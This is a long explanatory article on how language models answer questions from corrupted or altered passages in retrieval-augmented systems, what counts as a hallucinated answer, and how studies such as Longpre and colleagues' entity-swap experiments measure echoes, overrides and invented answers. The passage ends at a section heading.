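# Hallucinated answers from corrupted context: when a language model's answer is wrong and absent from the text it was given

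## How a language model answers from a supplied passage

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. People often give a model a passage, such as a web page or a company manual, and ask it to answer a question from that passage. If the passage contains an error, the model may repeat it or copy an irrelevant detail from another sentence. The model may also give a hallucinated answer, which is a wrong answer that the passage neither states nor supports. Such an answer is harder to explain than a repeated error because it can't be traced to a statement in the passage.

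Many people use systems that answer from supplied text. Google's AI Mode, which combines web search with a model's answers, had more than one billion monthly users by May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Google says AI Mode surpasses one billion monthly users*.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the question "Who did the US fight in World War I?" and a passage containing the sentence "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917." If Taiwan (the planted answer) replaces Germany (the correct answer), the passage still reads smoothly but supports a false answer.

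### Two sources of knowledge

A language model can answer from the supplied passage, also called the context, or from what it learned in training. Training stores a good deal of factual knowledge in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model trained on many accounts of the First World War can therefore name Germany in answer to a question about the war without any passage.

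Researchers test what a model has memorised by asking it questions without a supporting passage. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this closed-book question answering, after exams taken without notes. They trained several sizes of T5, a Google model, to answer this way. The best version matched the reference answer on about 35% of Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

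A model's closed-book answer is only indirect evidence of what it has stored, and a wrong answer does not show that the fact is missing. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the kind of text in which each fact would normally appear. When asked directly, the same models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts, or 11–12% when they could reason before answering.

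A model can also combine what it recalls from training with what it reads in the passage. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose training data is fully public, so it was possible to check whether an answer had been in that data. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset whose answers were in the training data, the 2.2-billion-parameter version was right about 25% of the time without a passage, and still only about 50% of the time when given some 200 words of text containing the answer. When every question came with a passage containing its answer, the models did better on questions whose answers had also been in the training data, which suggests that they were recalling as well as reading.

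It is hard to tell from a correct answer whether the model used the supplied passage or what it learned in training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey of systems that search before they answer, that a good score may reflect either source. Even when a citation is accurate, the model may have added it to an answer it could have given without the passage.

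Researchers call a disagreement between the two sources a knowledge conflict. The altered war passage creates one for any model that has memorised Germany as the answer. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives another example, in which a model has memorised Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services but the passage names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. The passage is right in this example and the model's memory is out of date, whereas in the Taiwan case the memory is right and the passage is wrong. The disagreement alone does not show which source to trust, and always following the passage, or always following memory, would give the wrong answer in one of these two cases.

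### From the question to the answer

The usual way to supply a passage is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. The builders of a RAG system cut a document collection into pieces before any question arrives. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each.

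A user then asks who the US fought in World War I, and the system searches the collection. It may look for pieces that share words with the question, or it may turn the question and every piece into lists of numbers and pick the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. The second method helps when a good passage uses different words from the question, and many systems use both. Lewis and colleagues kept the five or ten best pieces during training. The search ranks pieces by how well they fit the question, and the Taiwan sentence fits about as well as the original did.

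Next, the system places the chosen passages in the model's input beside the question. Many systems add an instruction to answer only from those passages, which can prevent a model from giving correct answers that it can produce without them. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, three true but off-topic passages together with that instruction. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it had been right 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% with unaltered passages from the search. For instance, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team without any passages, but answered "Not enough information" when the search had failed to find relevant ones. The result may not generalize, because it comes from one small model and 37 distinct questions about well-known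 subjects.

Search helps a language model most on questions it answers poorly from memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on building a language model, describes tests in which a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. Tang and colleagues describe newer systems in which the model decides when to search and what to search for. The passages it finds still normally go into the input as text.

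Finally the model writes the answer, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. If x is the question, z the passages and y₁, y₂, y₃ the successive tokens, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(y | x, z) = p(y₁ | x, z) × p(y₂ | x, z, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, z, y₁, y₂) × …

(In the original system of Lewis and colleagues, the generator processed each passage separately, and the system combined the results, giving more weight to passages with higher search scores.) The passages z appear in every factor, so they influence every token. But the model uses its parameters to compute each factor, and the formula doesn't set a word's probability to zero when the word is missing from z, so Taiwan, Germany and Spain are all possible outputs. This step also doesn't check the finished answer against the passage.

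A language model can start an answer from a retrieved passage and finish it from memory. Lewis and colleagues observed this in a system writing a quiz clue that mentioned the novel *The Sun Also Rises*. At the word "Sun", the system relied heavily on the one retrieved document that mentioned the book. After that word, its reliance evened out across all the documents, as if it no longer needed any particular one. The same kind of generator, given the opening "The Sun" and no documents, also completed the title.

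### Readers that select and readers that write

The reader is the component that turns passages into an answer. Older question-answering systems, unlike today's, mostly used extractive readers, which select a stretch of the supplied text and so cannot answer without a passage. An extractive reader learns to predict where the answer starts and ends. *Retrieving and Reading* (2021), a survey of such systems, notes that this approach assumes the text definitely contains the correct answer.

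An extractive reader copies its answer from the passage. Given the altered war passage, it can return "Taiwan", or it can misread the passage and copy a wrong answer from another part of it, such as "April 6, 1917". It cannot return "Spain" or "Germany", because neither name is in the altered text. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 answers from an extractive reader that matched neither the original answer nor its replacement. All 40 were in the text; 65% were unrelated stretches of the passage, 25% were variants of the replacement and 10% were variants of the original.

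A generative reader writes its answer token by token, so it can give an answer that does not appear in the passage. It can work from a passage that contains only clues to the answer, and it can fall back on memory when the search fails. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their generator was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, where an extractive reader would have scored zero. The other 88.2% are answers that did not match the reference, so they can include misreadings, hallucinated answers and correct answers in different words.

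*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022), a controlled comparison of nine readers, found that extractive readers did better on short passages and rare answers, while generative readers did better on long passages. The spread of general-purpose chatbots, which are generative, has made that design the standard in practice. Because a generative model can use words that aren't in the passage, it can supply a correct answer from memory, such as "Germany", or a wrong one, such as "Spain".

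### Five kinds of corruption

A passage is corrupted when its evidence has become false, misleading, incomplete or garbled. The war sentence can be corrupted in five ways, each of which can happen without an attacker.

| Kind of corruption | What the model receives | An ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer replaced | "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917." | A wrong name typed in editing, or a page gone stale |
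| Answer negated or made uncertain | "The United States never declared war on Germany", or "may have declared war" | A careless rewrite |
| Answer removed | "The United States declared war on April 6, 1917." | A deletion, or a cut in the wrong place |
| Text garbled | "Tne Unitcd Stales dec1ared vvar on Gerrnany" | Scanning software that misreads letters |
| True and false passages mixed | One passage with Germany, another with Taiwan | A search that returns pages in disagreement |

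An old article that names Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services was correct when it was written but is now out of date. Other pages were false from the start. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, a web search specialist describes asking Perplexity, an AI search service, for industry news and receiving details of a September 2025 change to Google's rankings that never happened. Both sources cited in the answer were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. The model had repeated what its passages contained, and no attacker was involved.

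The search system can also damage the text. The simplest way to split a document is into pieces of a fixed number of tokens, and Tang and colleagues note that this can cut the text in the middle of a thought. The search may then miss the piece that contains the answer, so the model receives an incomplete passage even though the original document is intact.

Mixed evidence appears to be common. Liu and Roth cite a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. That figure does not measure how often a model then answers wrongly. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a test, *SEALQA*, from questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results.

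Some corruption is deliberate. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reviews work on attackers who poison the collection that a system searches. Governments also spread false stories on the open web. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

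### Four answers to the same passage

Suppose a model receives the passage with Taiwan in it and the question about World War I. Apart from misreadings, four kinds of answer are possible:

- "Taiwan" is an echo. It repeats the planted answer.
- "Germany" is an override, a correct answer given although the passage supports a false one.
- "Spain" is a hallucinated answer. Spain was neutral in the war, and the passage does not mention it.
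- "The passage does not settle this" is an abstention.

A hallucinated answer has to be wrong as well as absent from the passage, whatever test a study uses to sort its answers. "Austria-Hungary" is also absent, but the United States did declare war on it, in December 1917. The word "hallucination" often has a broader meaning in the literature. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the most standard definition as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and note that material the source cannot confirm is sometimes true. On that definition "Germany" is a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage, and "Taiwan" is not. Longpre and colleagues use the word in much this way.

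Researchers also disagree about which answer is best. Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to follow its passage, so for them "Taiwan" was the right response. Setiawan wanted the model to notice that the passage was unreliable and abstain, and counted even a correct answer as a failure. Someone who wants to know about the war needs "Germany", and "Spain" fails by all three standards.

Even without a passage, how often a model declines to answer depends heavily on the model and on the wording of the request. On the 1,000 factual questions of Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, asked with no added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. When Epoch AI retested models and told them in a few added sentences that a wrong guess carried no penalty, their average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

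## Telling a hallucinated answer from other wrong answers

A hallucinated answer is both wrong and unsupported by the supplied text. These two conditions divide answers into four groups, which the table shows for the passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan.

| | In the supplied text, or implied by it | Absent from the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Germany", if another passage still has the true sentence | "Germany", if every passage has the false one (an override) |
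| Wrong | "Taiwan" (an echo) or "April 6, 1917" (a misreading) | "Spain" (a hallucinated answer) |

Abstentions are not in the table because they give no answer. "April 6, 1917" is in the same cell as "Taiwan" because a reader can still find the words it came from in the text, even though no sentence there identifies the enemy as a date.

Some answers that are right and absent from the text are lucky guesses. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions whose passages did not hold enough information for an answer. The leading models at the time still answered 35–62% of these questions correctly. The researchers think memory explains most of this, but some of the questions allowed only yes or no, so a blind guess had an even chance of being right. A model that guessed on 100 yes-or-no questions would get about 50 right, and only the other 50 would count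 as hallucinated answers. Counts of hallucinated answers therefore understate how often a model answers without support.

### Other meanings of "hallucination"

Longpre and colleagues treat "Germany" as the hallucination. They were describing models that "parrot answers memorized during training". A model that has memorised more true facts can score worse by that measure. They also used "hallucination" in a second sense when they sorted their leftover answers, for inventions found nowhere in the passage.

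Many benchmarks count every wrong answer that isn't an abstention. Joren and colleagues label each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which puts "Taiwan" and "Spain" together. Tests that supply no passage often do the same. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 factual questions and used this formula:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

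Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct answers and a the number of abstentions. The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is higher than the share of questions a model gets wrong. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly (81% of the remaining 61%).

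Other benchmarks use other denominators. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, divides wrong answers other than refusals by all incorrect responses, including refusals. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge without a passage, reports hallucinations as a share of all responses. On that test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. Setiawan uses the word most broadly, giving the name "Hallucination-when-Should-Abstain" to the measure that counts even correct answers as failures.

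Other researchers keep the broad definition of hallucination as content unfaithful to the source. Ji and colleagues divide it into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Under their definition, even a real email address that a model recites from its training data is a hallucination, because the source doesn't contain it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the same division and gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may be true but isn't in the source.

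Some finer classifications come closer to capturing the condition that the answer is absent from the given text. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 types of hallucination. One, "baseless information", covers unsupported content, but only in tasks that require the model to keep to its context. "Spain" would fit there and also under the paper's "factual recall error", since it is also factually false. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a question type that tests whether a model makes up a value missing from a supplied document. It treats this as a failure that an existing classification by cause had left out.

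Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, explain that definitions conflict because each assumes a standard of truth, a view of what the model can see, and a rule for which source to trust when sources disagree. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who studies general questions would not, because the reply is true.

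Their example of retrieval-augmented generation assumes that the retrieved documents are correct, which isn't true when someone has corrupted a passage. "Taiwan" and "Spain" are both false by the standard of the real world, but if the standard is the passage, treated as a complete account of events, the false answers are "Germany" and "Spain".

| Meaning of "hallucination" | "Taiwan" | "Germany" | "Spain" |
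|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and absent from the text | No | No | Yes |
| Memorised answer given against the passage | No | Yes | Only if memorised |
| Any wrong answer that isn't an abstention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Content unfaithful to the source | No | Yes | Yes |

### Sorting an answer step by step

The checks below run roughly from cheap to costly. An answer leaves the list at the first check that settles it.

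1. Set aside abstentions, including hedges that never name an answer.
2. Normalise the text. Put the answer and the reference answers in lower case, and strip punctuation and articles.
3. List the aliases of both the correct answer and the planted answer, including short forms, other name orders, spellings without accents, and numbers in other units.
4. Compare the answer with the correct answer and its aliases. A match is right, and it is an override if the passage supports a falsehood.
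5. Compare it with the planted answer and its aliases. A match is an echo.
6. Search every passage that the model received, including the irrelevant ones. A match is a misreading.
7. Ask whether the passages, taken together, imply the answer. If they do, it has support in the text even though the words are missing.
8. Confirm that what remains is false in the world, and only then label it hallucinated.

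Small programming errors can spoil the early steps. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of outdated facts in language models, a program kept only the first line of each output. Mistral, one of the models, began its outputs with a blank line, so the program recorded all its answers as empty until the researchers fixed the error. They then checked a sample of 128 outputs by hand, about 90 of them in full. The program had almost always distinguished the old fact from the new one, and had recognised "Abe Shinzo" as Shinzo Abe. When outputs were sorted into all five of the study's categories, agreement between the program and the hand check fell to about 90%. The disagreements were over whether an output named another entity or only described an office or organisation. They therefore affected the answers that matched neither fact, which is the group that would include any hallucinated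 answers.

Exact string matching is a larger source of error. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) compared it with BEM, a small model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. On a set of human-labelled answers, BEM agreed with the labels 89% of the time and exact matching 55%. On a sample from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one place, the figures were 92% and 22%. Exact matching rejects "3" when the reference is "three", and "0.5–1.4 m" when it is "50–140 cm".

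Many studies only compare the answer with the correct and planted ones. Setiawan, for example, counts every other answer as a hallucination, including names copied from an irrelevant passage and anything the text implies but doesn't state.

Deciding what a text implies takes judgement, and Joren and colleagues offer some useful rules. If a passage says that Bob's mother was born in New York, it does not follow that Bob was born there. It does follow if the passage adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish that Ali lives in France, since there is a Paris in Texas, but mentioning a train journey from Paris to Marseille does.

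Joren and colleagues also compared automatic ways to make a closely related judgement, whether a passage holds enough information to answer a question. On 115 cases labelled by hand, searching for the reference answer's words was right 81% of the time. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, was right 83% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93% of the time. The set was small and deliberately difficult, but if a word search does about as well on the narrower question of whether a text implies a given answer, it would be wrong in roughly one case in five. Researchers who can't read every answer usually use an automatic detector to make this judgement.

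### Wrong memory or new invention

A hallucinated answer may be a mistake the model already made without the passage, or one that appears only with the altered passage. The closed-book answer, which the model gives to the same question without any passage, helps to separate the two. Suppose the correct answer is "Germany" and the model answers "Spain" with the altered passage. If its closed-book answer is also "Spain", the most likely explanation is a wrong memory. If its closed-book answer is "Germany", the model could produce the right answer, and the mistake appeared only with the passage. If its closed-book answer is "France", the model was wrong both times, but "Spain" still appeared only with the passage.

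One closed-book answer is weak evidence, because a model may answer differently when asked again. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected six answers to each question, one generated by choosing the most probable token at every step and five generated with some randomness. They treated the model as lacking the fact if all six were wrong and as having it if all six were right, and left out the cases in between. They were testing whether the model had the correct answer. To identify a wrong memory, one would also check whether the wrong answer, "Spain", appears among the six.

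Even then, the passage may not have caused a new mistake. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and changed only the prompt, giving one worked example instead of three and adding an instruction to be factual and precise. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then got between 4% and 12% of these questions wrong. Mistral 7B, for instance, changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. The new prompt contained no passage and no false statements. An experiment on corrupted passages therefore needs a comparison that uses the same wording with the original passage.

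A wrong answer that the model remembers can also appear in the passage. Kortukov and colleagues describe a question about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model's closed-book answer was Beyoncé. If the model still answers Beyoncé after reading the passage, it may be recalling or misreading, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Under the procedure above, it counts as a misreading because the name is in the text. When Llama 2 7B kept a wrong closed-book answer, that answer also appeared in the passage 32–88% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5–28% across all questions.

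### Hard cases

Aliases are easy to mislabel. Suppose the correct answer is Germany and the corrupted text replaces it with Taiwan. A program that has aliases only for the correct answer will accept "the German Empire", another name for Germany in 1917, but it will label "Formosa", an old name for Taiwan, as hallucinated. "Formosa" is an echo, because it refers to the answer given in the text.

Shortened names can also be misclassified as hallucinations. In one of Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, "New Amsterdam" defeats the Bay of Pigs invasion, and the model answered "Amsterdam". Setiawan's rule counts an answer as an echo only if it equals or contains the planted name, so it would classify "Amsterdam" as a hallucination even though a search of the passage would find the word.

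An answer can be absent from the text but still follow from it by arithmetic. Suppose a passage says a ship carried 1,200 passengers and 300 crew, and someone changes 1,200 to 2,200. A model is asked how many people were aboard and answers 2,500. That number is wrong and appears nowhere in the passage, but it is the sum of 2,200 and 300. This answer is also an echo, because the model has passed on the planted error.

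The reverse problem is a true answer that neither the passage nor the reference list contains, such as "Austria-Hungary" in the war example. The reference answer may also be wrong. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 apparent errors made by a method that judges whether a passage answers a question. In 26 of them, the dataset's label was wrong, especially in Natural Questions. The share of wrong labels in the full datasets should be lower, because the check covered only cases where the method and the label disagreed, and wrong labels are more common among those.

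Finally, the label can depend on a passage irrelevant to the question. A search for American declarations of war might return the altered sentence together with a page on the Spanish–American War of 1898. If the model copies "Spain" from that page, its answer is a misreading. Setiawan's test puts one altered passage among four that lack the answer, so checking only the altered passage would miss anything copied from the other four. To tell these cases apart later, researchers need to keep everything the model received.

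### What the leftover answers contain when the passage is true

Because Kortukov and colleagues used real, unaltered documents, their experiment shows how many leftover answers appear without corruption. They asked each model questions without a document and kept the questions it got wrong. They then removed questions where the wrong answer didn't conflict with the document, and asked the rest again with a document that contained the correct answer. So the model's memory was wrong and the document was right, the opposite of the Taiwan case. The models date from 2023, and current ones may behave differently.

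Averaged over six datasets, Llama 2 7B changed to the correct answer 77.0% of the time, kept its memorised answer 1.6% of the time and changed to something else 21.3% of the time. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, had almost the same averages, at 77.4%, 2.2% and 20.6%. The "something else" category holds every answer that BEM judged wrong and that did not exactly match the closed-book answer, so it includes reworded versions of the memorised answer. For Llama, its share ranged from 9.3% to 36.3% across the datasets.

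It would be easy to read the 21% as a hallucination rate. But Kortukov and colleagues went through 100 of these answers by hand, all from Mixtral on Natural Questions, and found mostly other things:

| Reason for the label | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 42 |
| Right, but the dataset's label was wrong | 13 |
| Copied from another part of the passage | 13 |
| Error in reading a table | 12 |
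| Right, but different from the reference answer | 10 |
| Wrongly claimed that the passage had no answer | 5 |
| Absent from the passage | 4 |
| Passage illegible or insufficient | 3 |

Twenty-three answers were right, and only four were labelled as absent from the passage. The counts add up to 102, two more than the sample, so either a few answers have two labels or a count is slightly off, but the difference is too small to matter here.

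Mixtral's residual category on Natural Questions was 21.4% of answers. If about 4% of those were absent from the passage, hallucinated answers made up a little under 1% of the total. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. It could also be higher, because the labels record why an answer failed, and some badly formatted answers or misread tables may also have produced words that weren't in the passage. Wrong memories that the model repeated exactly are in a separate category and add at most another 1.7%. Even with generous allowances, the residual category is several times larger than the share of hallucinated answers supported by the hand check.

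Another experiment in the same paper fits this interpretation. When Kortukov and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, Mixtral's residual category on Natural Questions fell from 21.4% to 12.4%. The drop is 9 points, and 42% of 21.4% is also about 9 points, so the examples may mainly have taught the model the expected format. They may also have improved its reading, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

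The scoring method changes the total even more. Llama 2 7B's residual category grew to between 34% and 66%, depending on the dataset, with exact matching and without the step that removed questions where memory and document agreed. The model was the same, so the increase doesn't mean it made up more answers.

Residual categories in other studies can contain other kinds of response. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses "neither" for responses that follow neither the passage nor the model's memory, and describes them as hedging and refusals. In one of its experiments, a DeepSeek model gave such responses 25.5% of the time, and the other models between 0.7% and 5.9%. Reading "neither" as "hallucinated" would make DeepSeek appear to have invented the most answers, when in those responses it had mostly declined to commit to one.

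## Swapping the answer in a passage: the first measurements

The passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan comes from an experiment that Longpre and colleagues published in 2021. They used a program to plant false answers in passages, asked models questions about the altered text, and counted how often the models gave the correct answer, the planted answer or something else. They mostly tested versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, which they had trained to read a question and a passage and write a short answer. Current chatbots are far more capable, so the percentages below may not hold for them.

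### How the swap works

Longpre and colleagues started from Natural Questions and from NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles. Each item they used has a question, a passage and an answer that appears in the passage. Their method amounts to five steps:

1. Use software that recognises names in text to find items whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and drop the rest.
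2. Ask the model each question with the intact passage, and keep only the questions it gets right.
3. Choose a replacement answer and put it in place of every mention of the original answer.
4. Ask the question again with the altered passage.
5. Count how often the model gives the original answer, the replacement or some other answer.

The model always received a passage known to contain the answer, so a bad search could not cause errors in the test. Because of step 2, the model's error rate on the intact passages is zero by design. Errors after the swap therefore result from the change to the text, although some might result from any change, even a harmless one.

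The researchers chose replacements in four ways. The table uses their example of a passage about the gates of heaven, which Saint Peter guards. The last two columns give the results of a human check on 80–100 examples of each kind.

| Swap | Replacement | Example | Grammatical | Annotators picked the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | A random answer of the same type from the same collection | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
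| Different type | A random answer of another type | the United Nations | 16% | Not measured |
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | A name of the same type, chosen by how many people view its Wikipedia page | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| None | The original answer | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The different-type swap scores low for grammar because it is meant to be absurd. The alias swap introduces no falsehood, so it shows how much a model's answers change when only the wording changes.

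For the last column, annotators marked the words in the passage that answered the question. They marked something other than the planted answer in 18% of passages with same-type swaps, and something other than the original answer in 9% of intact passages. Some altered passages therefore confused people too, so a model's failure to give the planted answer in those cases was not necessarily a reading error.

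### What the memorisation ratio leaves out

With same-type swaps, the reader trained on Natural Questions gave the planted answer about half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the set of questions. For a reader trained on NewsQA, that figure reached 75%. Longpre and colleagues summarised such results with a measure they called the memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

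Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original answer, and p_s is the share that give the substitute, or planted, answer. The ratio compares overrides with echoes and leaves out every "other" answer, the category that would include any hallucinated answers. For example, a model that answers 100 questions with 10 original answers, 30 planted ones and 60 others has a ratio of 25%, the same as a model with 25 original answers, 75 planted ones and no others.

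The ratio is still useful for studying reliance on memory. It rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest, both on training questions and on new questions with familiar answers. It also rose when the researchers trained the reader on passages from a worse search, and it fell to almost nothing when they trained it on altered passages. We can't tell from these changes whether the model gave more or fewer hallucinated answers.

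The memorisation ratio is easy to mistake for a share of all answers. On a conference poster, Longpre and colleagues wrote that models repeated the original answer 29.5% of the time on Natural Questions. That figure is the memorisation ratio, and the share of all answers was about 20%. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, likewise described the ratio as the proportion of conflict examples in which a model keeps its earlier answer. This is correct only if the model never gives an answer other than the original or the substitute.

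Some later studies avoided the problem by using multiple-choice questions. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had models choose between their own memorised answer, a planted answer and "uncertain". *ConflictBank* (2024), which tested 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters, counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. This format makes scoring easier, but a model that can only choose from a list can't invent an answer, so these studies can't measure hallucinated answers of the "Spain" kind.

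### How many answers were "other", and how confident the model was

We can work out how large the "other" group was from a separate comparison in the 2021 paper. Longpre and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its answer before and after a same-type swap for training questions, new Natural Questions items and NewsQA. They also split the new items by whether the answer had appeared in training as the answer to some question.

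On new questions with familiar answers, confidence was lower after the swap in 62.0% of cases where the model gave the original answer, 70.2% where it gave the planted answer and 85.9% where it gave another answer. The overall figure was 74.4%. That figure is an average of the other three, weighted by how common each kind of answer was. The memorisation ratio for these questions was 27.1%, so if x is the share of "other" answers:

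74.4 = 85.9x + (1 − x)(0.271 × 62.0 + 0.729 × 70.2)

This gives x ≈ 0.36. The same calculation for all four sets of questions gives the estimates below, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Questions | Memorisation ratio | Original answer | Planted answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training | 29.5% | 20% | 48% | 33% |
| Natural Questions, new, familiar answers | 27.1% | 17% | 47% | 36% |
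| Natural Questions, new, unfamiliar answers | 1.5% | 1% | 61% | 38% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 5% | 52% | 42% |

The third row shows why the ratio is a poor guide to hallucinated answers. The model missed the planted answer in nearly four cases out of ten, even though its ratio of 1.5% suggests that it follows the passage almost perfectly. "Other" means any answer that did not exactly match the original or the replacement, including shortened names and words copied from elsewhere in the passage.

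Confidence fell most often for "other" answers on all four sets, in 77–87% of cases. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a system could abstain when its confidence is low, though they add that this only exchanges wrong answers for no answers. A drop in confidence would also be a poor way to pick out "other" answers, because confidence fell in most of the remaining cases too. On NewsQA, it fell almost as often for original answers (75.7%) as for "other" answers (77.1%). Measuring the drop also requires the model's confidence on the intact passage, which someone who has only the corrupted passage doesn't know.

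### What the "other" answers contained

To see what the residual "other" category contained, Longpre and colleagues read 40 of its answers for each of three kinds of swap, leaving out popularity swaps.

| What the "other" answer was | Same type | Different type | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated: not in the passage | 47.5% | 65% | 15% |
| An unrelated stretch of the passage | 17.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
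| A variant of the original answer | 7.5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| A variant of the replacement | 12.5% | 7.5% | None |
| Another correct answer | 12.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Something else | 2.5% | 0% | 15% |

The extractive reader described earlier gave no hallucinated answers, because it can only copy text from the passage. It still gave "other" answers at least 15% of the time, and 27% on NewsQA, so the swap disrupted it too.

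One hallucinated answer came from a question about the meaning of "El Pollo Loco". The original answer was "The Crazy Chicken", and the altered passage said that the phrase means "Chile". The model answered correctly when given the intact passage, but when given the altered one it answered "the oiled bird". This answer keeps part of the right meaning, since a chicken is a bird.

Hallucinated answers become more common as the replacement becomes less plausible, rising from 6 out of 40 answers (15%) for aliases to 19 out of 40 for same-type swaps and 26 out of 40 (65%) for different-type swaps. Longpre and colleagues think the implausibility itself leads models to invent an answer or pick a random stretch of text. The gap between aliases and same-type swaps is unlikely to be chance, but with samples this small, the gap between same-type and different-type swaps could be.

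These are also percentages of the "other" answers, not of all answers. If a model gave very few "other" answers after a different-type swap, 65% of them would still be a small number. The published results for different-type swaps are memorisation ratios, which don't show how many "other" answers there were. For example, when a name replaced a date or a number, the ratio was at least 83% on training questions and on new questions with familiar answers. The paper describes this as giving the original answer at least 83% of the time, which repeats the poster's mistake.

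### A rough rate for same-type swaps

For same-type swaps there is enough information for an estimate. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, give the 2021 results as 17% original answers and 47% planted ones, which agree with the second row of the table of estimates. That leaves 36% "other". If 47.5% of those were hallucinated, the rate is:

0.36 × 0.475 ≈ 0.17

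So about 17% of all answers were hallucinated, which would make them about as common as overrides and about a third as common as echoes.

The estimate is rough, mainly because it rests on only 40 answers. The true share of "other" answers that are hallucinated could plausibly be from 33% to 62%, which puts the rate between about 12% and 22%. Longpre and colleagues also don't state which set of questions the 40 answers came from, so the two numbers multiplied together may describe different questions. The rate applies only to questions that the model had answered correctly with the intact passage and whose answers are names, dates or numbers. It could be higher or lower on a mixture of easy and hard questions.

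Alias swaps help show how much of the 17% comes from the false statement rather than the change of wording. After an alias swap, at least 15% of answers were "other", and 15% of those were hallucinated, so hallucinations made up at least 2% of all answers. Unless the "other" share for aliases was several times higher than 15%, most of the hallucinated answers after same-type swaps were due to the false content or the awkward text it produced.

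### Reading a hundred passages instead of one

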